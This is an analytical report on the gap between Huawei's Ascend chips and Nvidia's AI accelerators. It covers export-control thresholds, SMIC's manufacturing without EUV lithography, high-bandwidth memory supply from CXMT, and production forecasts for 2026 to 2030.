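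Even the ranking of Huawei's own chips depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP, the measure in the American rules, than its predecessor, the 910C, and the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that Huawei was going backwards. But the 910C has no circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, and the 950 is faster on work that suits them. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compared the 910C with Nvidia's B200 and found a ratio of 3, down from about 10 between Chinese and Western chips in 2018. So Epoch AI described a shrinking ratio in 2025 and a growing one in 2026, using different chips and probably different formats.

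### The gap that the rules themselves allow

The 23.6-fold and 3.54-fold gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated measure how far behind the export rules would keep China if they worked perfectly. Each is the TPP of the B300, the fastest Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, divided by the TPP of the fastest chip Nvidia could export to China. That chip was the H20 under the rules of early 2025, which gives the 23.6-fold gap, and later the H200, which gives the 3.54-fold gap. The 2022 rule, which exempted chips with slow links, had also left a 3.54-fold gap.

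The formula converts a 23.6-fold gap to about 6.5 years and a 3.54-fold gap to about 2.6 years. The gap narrowed less for a buyer with a fixed budget. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and it offers 2.57 times as much as the H200.

These figures also include the gain from shorter number formats. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value. The B300's 14,000 trillion operations at 4 bits give a TPP of 56,000, while its 4,500 trillion at 8 bits give 36,000. Measured at 8 bits, the B300's TPP would have been about 15 times the H20's and 2.3 times the H200's. These smaller multiples are more relevant to someone who trains models in 8-bit arithmetic.

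The estimate also assumes that nobody evades the controls and that no company outside them sells a comparable chip. The second assumption was already doubtful for the H20. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations put the best American chips at about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones, so a Chinese company that could get a 910C was behind by a factor of about five on paper, whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell it. The figure of 23.6 measures how strict the rule was. It would measure China's actual shortfall only if Huawei's chips did not exist or were too scarce to buy.

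### Total output in H100-equivalents

Comparing individual chips leaves out how many each side makes. To add up chips of different speeds, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a B300 as about 2.3. For the 910C, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

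Epoch AI estimates from a model of memory supplies that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average between six and seven times as powerful, so its output is about 26 times as large. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months. A ratio of 26 is 4.7 doublings, so at that rate Huawei lags Nvidia by about 3.5 years.

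The output ratio is nearly four times the single-chip ratio, but the output lag is slightly shorter. Output doubles almost twice as fast as chip speed because the industry makes more chips each year as well as better ones. Each doubling of the output ratio therefore adds nine months to the lag, while each doubling of the single-chip ratio adds 17 months.

The 3.5-year estimate is probably somewhat too long. The nine-month figure covers every large maker, so it is only a proxy for Nvidia's own growth. It also understates growth in 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power rose about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Counting back from mid-2026, using the nine-month figure to the start of 2024 and the faster 2023 rate before that, gives a lag of about three years.

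### From output to usable computing power and finished models

The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production, because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The ratio between the countries is therefore about 7, compared with 26 between the two companies. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, China's stock is about 20 months behind America's.

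Developers rent computing power from other companies and across borders, so the location of chips doesn't determine who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts the computing power that developers use separately from what they own. A large training run also needs many chips that can work together, so the size of the biggest sites matters as well as the national total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

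H100-equivalents also measure rated speed, which can differ from speed in use. The 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's TPP, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that it delivers only 60 per cent of the H100's performance in practice. If that is typical, counting 910Cs in H100-equivalents overstates their usable power by a third. The error matters more as China relies more on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, and warns that real performance may differ.

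Rated speed can also understate the newest chips' performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips. A country without the newest chips may therefore be further behind in running agents than it is in H100-equivalents.

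The gap in ability between finished models has a clear meaning only when measured in time. A model that answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly is not twice as capable as one that answers 40 per cent, because the scores depend on how hard the questions are. But an analyst can still measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that lag at seven months on average since 2023. This is compatible with a lag of three years or more in chip output, since Chinese developers also use foreign chips and learn from other developers' methods and models. Analysts therefore can't reliably infer from a strong Chinese model that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia, or from Huawei's small output that Chinese models are years behind.

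## Chip performance and manufacturing

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years, largely because of the factories that make them. American rules have barred TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei since 2020, so the Ascend line depends on SMIC, which has no EUV machines. How long the lag lasts depends on how fast Huawei can make its chips run using SMIC's older equipment, and on when China has its own EUV machine.

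### Five ways to make a chip faster

A chip's peak speed depends on how many arithmetic circuits it has, how fast they run and how long the numbers they process are. Designers can fit in more circuits by using denser transistors, larger dies (single pieces of silicon), more dies in one package, or stacked dies. They can also build circuits for shorter numbers. The gains multiply, so a chip with 20 per cent denser transistors and twice as much silicon has 2.4 times as many transistors.

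The controls most directly affect transistor density, which depends on lithography. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million.

Defects limit the size of a die, although no rule does. If they fall at random on the silicon, the share of dies that work is Y = e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI applies this formula to Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would, and 800 is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the formula explains Huawei's odd choice of smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which has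 two of about 400 square millimetres. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the 910C, has two of about 665. At the assumed defect rate, the smaller size raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer provides twice as much working silicon, but each chip has 40 per cent less silicon.

Huawei can obtain packaging much more easily, since Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Lithography controls do not restrict chip design, so Huawei could add circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit number formats to the Ascend 950 without better machines.

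At 8 bits, Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Roughly a factor of 2 comes from the amount of silicon, because the B300's two dies are near the maximum size. Density, clock speed, power supply and design together account for the remaining factor of about 2.25. At 4 bits, Nvidia's extra circuits add a further factor of 1.5, which brings the ratio to 6.75. The lack of EUV lithography makes Huawei's transistors less dense and its yields so poor that large dies are too expensive.

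### Printing fine patterns without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance at which lines repeat, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and in practice cannot go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with a lower NA of 0.33, an EUV machine can print lines that repeat at about a third of that distance.

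The densest layers of a 7 nm chip have lines that repeat every 30 to 40 nm, too close for a single DUV exposure, so factories use multipatterning. They can divide the pattern between two masks, each of which prints every second line. They can also print coarse lines, coat the sides of those lines with a thin film and then remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. The second method halves the spacing from 80 to 40 nm, and repeating it brings the spacing to 20 nm, fine enough for a 5 nm-class chip.

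Every extra exposure takes machine time, so a factory that exposes a layer three times gets a third as many wafers through the machine for that layer. Each pattern also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Between exposures the factory has to deposit and etch more films, and any of these steps can ruin a chip. As a hypothetical example, if 40 extra steps each spoiled half a per cent of the chips, together they would spoil about 18 per cent.

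Other companies had already shown that making 7 nm chips with DUV machines is possible but difficult. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 entirely with DUV machines, then brought in EUV the following year. Intel relied on multipatterning for a process of similar density and was about three years late. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

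A state-backed company can keep producing chips at high cost if the government wants them badly enough. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the controls on chipmaking machines raise China's cost of producing chips at the scale that frontier AI needs. Multipatterning therefore limits SMIC's output of large chips more than it limits which node SMIC can reach, at least down to about 5 nm.

### Forecasts about SMIC and what happened

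SMIC had already made chips more advanced than the 16 or 14 nm export-control threshold when the Bureau of Industry and Security set it in October 2022. Three months earlier, analysts had taken apart a bitcoin-mining machine and found a 7 nm SMIC chip. Mining chips are small and repetitive, though, so it was still unclear whether SMIC could make a full processor the same way.

Huawei showed that China could make 7 nm chips in August 2023, when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Three weeks later, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that she had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". That reassurance no longer holds for phone chips, since Huawei's phones now ship in the tens of millions. It has held up better for AI chips, whose dies are several times larger.

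Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC hoped to make 5 nm phone processors that year, but the phones Huawei launched in late 2024 still used 7 nm processors. SMIC's N+3 process reached customers about a year later, in Huawei's Mate 80.

Sources classify SMIC's N+3 process differently. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations still described SMIC as stuck at 7 nm, and in May 2026 GDN Online reported that most observers put China's proven capability at around that level. Epoch AI calls the process 5–7 nm class. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because N+3's density falls between that of TSMC's 7 nm process, introduced in 2018, and its 5 nm process, introduced in 2020.

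By that comparison, SMIC was about five years behind TSMC when the Mate 60 Pro appeared, and somewhat more than five when N+3 did. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) also puts the gap at about five years, as ITIF did two years earlier. SMIC's progress looks likely to slow. Epoch AI expects N+4, the process Huawei will probably use for its 2028 chip, to be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3, and SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. That would put SMIC in 2028 roughly where TSMC was in 2020.

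TSMC's transistor density will still be only about double SMIC's. That gap amounts to many years because even TSMC now improves density slowly. Huawei's chips lag by less than SMIC's process does, since Huawei can also gain speed from packaging and number formats.

### A Chinese EUV machine

Most Western forecasts long assumed that China was many years from building an EUV machine. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. A year later Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

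China's EUV prototype came sooner than most outsiders had expected, but a factory needs much more than a source of EUV light. The machine has to expose thousands of wafers a day for months with few stoppages, using mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometre, and the factory also needs suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time, because they know the method works and some of them have done it before. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030. If the project produces working chips in 2030, as people close to it predict, mass production is unlikely before the early 2030s.

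### The Ascend chips against Nvidia's

TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes how Huawei moved from years of secrecy about its chips to publishing detailed plans, which made forecasts possible. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the roadmap of yearly doublings in September 2025 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Xu also repeated the previous year's admission that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

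The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's roadmap with Nvidia's. It concluded that the best American chips, then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI forecasts a similar ratio of 17.5. Huawei's chips now have about half the H100's 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

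The two analyses differ on how much Huawei can still improve. The Council on Foreign Relations expected little progress because the 910C was already among the most powerful chips made at 7 nm. It also suspected that TSMC had made most or all of the 910-series dies, after Huawei illicitly obtained nearly three million of them in 2023 and 2024. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, and the 950's smaller dies are consistent with a move to a factory with worse yields. Chinese factories were therefore less capable than the 910C's speed suggested.

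But chips can get faster without a new manufacturing process. Epoch AI points out that Huawei plans to make the 950 and its successor, the 960, on the same N+3 process. Huawei promises that the 970 will be four times as fast as the 950. The denser N+4 process would provide a factor of 1.2, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from larger dies and more dies per package. That could work, but bigger packages have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

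Huawei then brought its release dates forward. On 17 September 2026 it announced that the 960DT, the version for training, would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) puts the two chips nine and three months ahead of plan. The 960DT matches the speed Huawei had promised for the 960 a year earlier, according to the figures in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026), a Chinese report from the event. Huawei also raised the speed of the 960PR. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports 4-bit performance at twice the expected level, which would be about 8 petaflops if the 2025 roadmap is the baseline. The later dates come from *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), another Chinese report.

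| Chip | Date in the 2025 roadmap | Date as of September 2026 | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | In production since early 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 in the 2025 roadmap | About 8, up from 4 |
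| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 |
| Ascend 980 | None given | 2029 | About 8, if speed doubles again | About 16, if speed doubles again |

These changes weaken the forecast of a 17.5-fold gap, which compares Rubin with the Ascend 950. Rubin would be 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT and about 4.4 times as fast as a 960PR with 8 petaflops. The lag in years shrinks less. The 960DT would match the H100's 8-bit speed a little over four years after the H100 began shipping, instead of about five under the old plan. The 960PR could shorten the lag further. Epoch AI expected Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, when the Ascend 970 would reach 8 petaflops. If the 960PR reaches that speed in the third quarter of 2027, Huawei would be less than three years behind at 4 bits.

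That last comparison probably understates Huawei's lag. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT because Huawei designed it for reading users' prompts, a stage of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. If the 960PR follows the same pattern, it will be further behind on training and on generating answers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that some of the announced numbers still need to be confirmed in a datasheet and that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. However, Huawei did have the 950PR in mass production in the promised quarter. Three to four years remains a fair estimate of the lag in 2027, and the lower end is more plausible than it was before September.

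### LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented LogicFolding, a way to get round the limit on transistor density. It divides a processor's circuits between two or more dies and bonds them face to face, so more transistors fit in each square millimetre. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves power and allows higher speeds. He said Huawei would make 1.4 nm chips this way by 2031, Fortune reports. GDN Online describes the target more precisely as a transistor density equivalent to 1.4 nm, and notes that Huawei gave no independent performance data.

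A folded chip's transistors would still be 5–7 nm class. According to Epoch AI, the chip could match the density of a true 1.4 nm chip, but it would use more power, cost more and have a lower yield. TSMC aims to have its own 1.4 nm-class process in production by 2029.

Huawei is starting with phones, and reports that partial folding raised the density of its 2026 Kirin processor by 54 per cent, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The starting figure is well above the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for SMIC's N+3 process, so Huawei's figures may not be directly comparable with estimates for TSMC. Huawei also reports 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher top clock speed, but it measured these at different voltages, so the chip cannot achieve both gains at once.

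Folding an AI chip is much harder than folding a phone processor. A phone processor gives off about 10 watts of heat, while an Ascend chip gives off hundreds, and heat from the buried layer has to escape through the other one. Yields also multiply, because both dies in a stack must work. With the 70 per cent yield that Epoch AI assumes for a phone die, about half of two-die stacks would contain two good dies. For 800-square-millimetre dies, the share would be between 1 and 2 per cent, before bonding failures. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of this waste, but it requires placing each die separately with extreme precision.

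The export rules do little to stop the early stages, because most machines for bonding two layers are not controlled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But controls cover some tools for etching and filling the vertical connections, which matter more for stacks of three or more layers. Huawei would probably need such stacks to reach its 2031 target.

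The first folded Ascend chip, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack logic dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for Huawei's unfolded chip of the same year. From 2028 to 2030, stacking would widen Nvidia's density advantage from about two-fold to nearly four-fold.

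### Whether the gap will last

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap that the export rules allow and judge that such gaps seldom last. The Council on Foreign Relations takes Huawei's growing shortfall as evidence that the controls are working. SMIC's record since 2022 gives some support to both views. SMIC had already passed the 14 nm limit when the Bureau of Industry and Security set it. Its 7 nm processors were in phones within a year of the rule, and it has since made them denser. Huawei should pass the H100 in 2027. If the controls were meant to keep China below any of these fixed levels, they delayed it by a few years at most. But TSMC and Nvidia have kept improving, and by the most common estimate SMIC is as far behind TSMC as it was in 2024.

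Chipmakers that trail the leader have usually been able to buy the same tools. Samsung and Intel buy their EUV machines from ASML, as TSMC does, so a company that falls behind can catch up by using the same equipment better. SMIC cannot buy these machines, so past cases of catching up are a weak guide to how long its lag will last.

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but in 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse before ASML could deliver it. In December 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote that the company had finished developing its 7 nm process and that the most critical work on 5 nm and 3 nm was waiting for EUV machines.

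TSMC began EUV production in 2019 and made 5 nm chips in 2020 and 3 nm chips at the end of 2022. If the Dutch had allowed the sale and more machines to follow, SMIC, moving at half TSMC's pace, would have reached 5 nm in about 2021 and 3 nm in about 2026. Its process would now be close to the one Nvidia will use for Rubin, which would remove most of the twofold difference in density. Fewer processing steps would also have raised yields, so Huawei could have kept its dies large and recovered much of the twofold difference in silicon area. Huawei's best chip might then trail the B300 by a factor of two or three instead of nearly seven.

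This is close to a best case for China. A single machine would have been useful mainly for development, since a 5 nm factory prints more than ten layers with EUV and needs many machines for volume production. China would also have needed ASML's engineers to keep servicing its machines after 2022. Still, the example suggests that a Dutch licensing decision three years before the first AI chip rule accounts for more of today's gap in chip speed than any limit on Nvidia's exports. It also suggests that once China has its own EUV machines, SMIC could move through the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes much faster than it has moved since 2020, because its engineers have spent years on the other steps of making dense chips.

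## Memory supply and total output

Huawei could in principle make up for its slower chips by making more of them than Nvidia does, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as Huawei's stated strategy. Huawei's average chip this year is worth about 0.6 of an H100, so matching Nvidia's estimated 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 39 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million. The main obstacle to making more is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than the factories that make the processors.

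### Why memory became the limit

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026, and that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. It estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory is the tighter constraint. Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or allow sales of better lithography machines.

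Huawei had enough memory until recently because it bought so much before the controls took effect. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips, so it sold its HBM to Chinese customers instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained overall. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the month's shipments were enough for up to 875,000 of them, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would mean the memory controls took up to two years to have their full effect.

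Huawei also had a stockpile of roughly 2.9 million processor dies, which it obtained from TSMC through a shell company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two. The teardown that found TSMC's dies in the 910C also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, as the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) noted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Huawei's best chip of 2025 therefore depended on foreign suppliers for both its main parts.

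### From memory wafers to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's model starts with memory and works forward to computing power:

1. It takes the number of wafers that Chinese companies start each month for HBM. Nearly all of these come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that HBM stacks in layers. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT started about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth for XMC, a smaller company.
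2. It allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, most of the year's new wafers become chips in 2027. These two assumptions about timing cut the estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.
3. It subtracts the memory lost to defects. For HBM3 with eight layers, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of memory dies work and that 70 per cent of the output survives stacking, which leaves about 25 per cent.
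4. It gives Huawei 75 per cent of CXMT's usable HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers take more. Huawei gets all of XMC's.
5. It divides Huawei's memory by the amount each chip needs, then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their rated speed.

The result for 2026 is 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with faster memory. Each has four stacks of eight memory dies, so they need 7.7 million good dies. At a yield of 25 per cent, the factories would have to start production of about 31 million. A 950DT counts as half an H100, so the total is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half of one per cent of Nvidia's output.

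### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use other memory. The chip numbers below are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
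| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and only 6 per cent even at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

The HBM shortage probably explains why Huawei makes the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. A purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei can sell this version for processing users' prompts and save its HBM for chips that generate answers.

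Epoch AI based its figure for the 910C on an inventory calculation. It assumes that 80 per cent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The chips that Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of those, counting the fifth of chips that it assumes fail in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. This last number is the weakest in the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products, and it calls the result highly speculative.

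The 910Cs provide almost two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for 2026, and Huawei cannot repeat that production in 2027 without a new source of foreign memory. Without any foreign HBM, its 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

### How the limit moves by 2028

To see what China could sustain by itself, Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggling. It splits the ratio between them into two parts:

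ratio of computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | About 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | About 100 |

In 2026 Nvidia's advantage over Huawei comes mostly from having far more memory. By 2028 the Chinese memory maker CXMT should be making much more HBM with fewer defects, but Nvidia's newer chips will do much more arithmetic per gigabyte. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow from 120,000 to about a million H100-equivalents, still only 1 per cent of Nvidia's. From then on, more Chinese memory would help Huawei less than it would help a company with faster chips.

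The ninefold figure depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose design is still uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip, while reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Nvidia may choose a smaller amount because HBM is scarce worldwide. Huawei could also put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more processor dies to use the same total supply of memory, and SMIC's capacity could again limit output.

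The gap is smaller for work that depends on moving data quickly, such as generating long answers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in total memory bandwidth over Huawei's domestic output to fall from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028.

Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output without bringing it close to Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, it would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Making more chips with slower memory would also raise Huawei's output, but the 2028 projection leaves those chips out.

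Epoch AI's high-growth case assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above another estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, equal to 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028. This range is rough because it relies on a guess about the speed and memory of a chip that Huawei has barely described. But even 18 million is less than Nvidia's output in 2026, so in this optimistic case Huawei's output would be more than four years behind Nvidia's, compared with about three to three and a half years today.

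### Earlier forecasts of Huawei's output

In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). This is the best-known official figure, but later estimates were much higher.

| Source | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
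|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, optimistic case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Council on Foreign Relations assumed 800,000 chips, a deliberately high figure that was double the highest public estimate it knew of. It cited SemiAnalysis as estimating 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had given roughly that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI also gives 800,000, but its figure is not fully independent because it takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis.

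Foreign parts probably explain much of the official underestimate. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as speaking of "production capacity", and an assessment of Chinese factories alone would miss the dies from TSMC and the memory from Samsung. Patel and colleagues think the figure also underestimated SMIC, which they expected to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The House committee's chairman doubted that China could make the 910C in quantity. Events in 2026 support the higher estimate of SMIC's output. If Epoch AI is right about the 950s, Huawei needs about 2.1 million dies for them this year, and SMIC has to make most of these, though they are smaller than the 910C's.

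Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's 2026 chip output. Their estimate for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But they expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, whereas Huawei planned to ship 750,000 chips with it.

The House committee's letter cites a news report that the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales relied partly on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI puts the number at 430,000. In six months, American officials had gone from a forecast about four times too low to one several times too high.

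Forecasts of Huawei's share have been much more stable, because errors of several hundred thousand chips barely change it when Nvidia makes millions of much faster ones. Even in its optimistic case, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei to produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's result. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, gave senators a lower forecast from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which put Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of total American output.

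### CXMT in late 2026

CXMT had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The lack of EUV machines hurts CXMT less than it hurts SMIC, because DRAM makers can advance further without them. Wang and colleagues point out that Micron made the equivalent of CXMT's next generation without EUV.

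CXMT's record on HBM is mixed. It started making HBM2, an old generation, before its 2026 target, as Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported. In October 2025, DigiTimes reported that CXMT had sent samples of the newer HBM3 to Huawei and planned volume production in 2026. By June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably, and thought it might skip to the next version, HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

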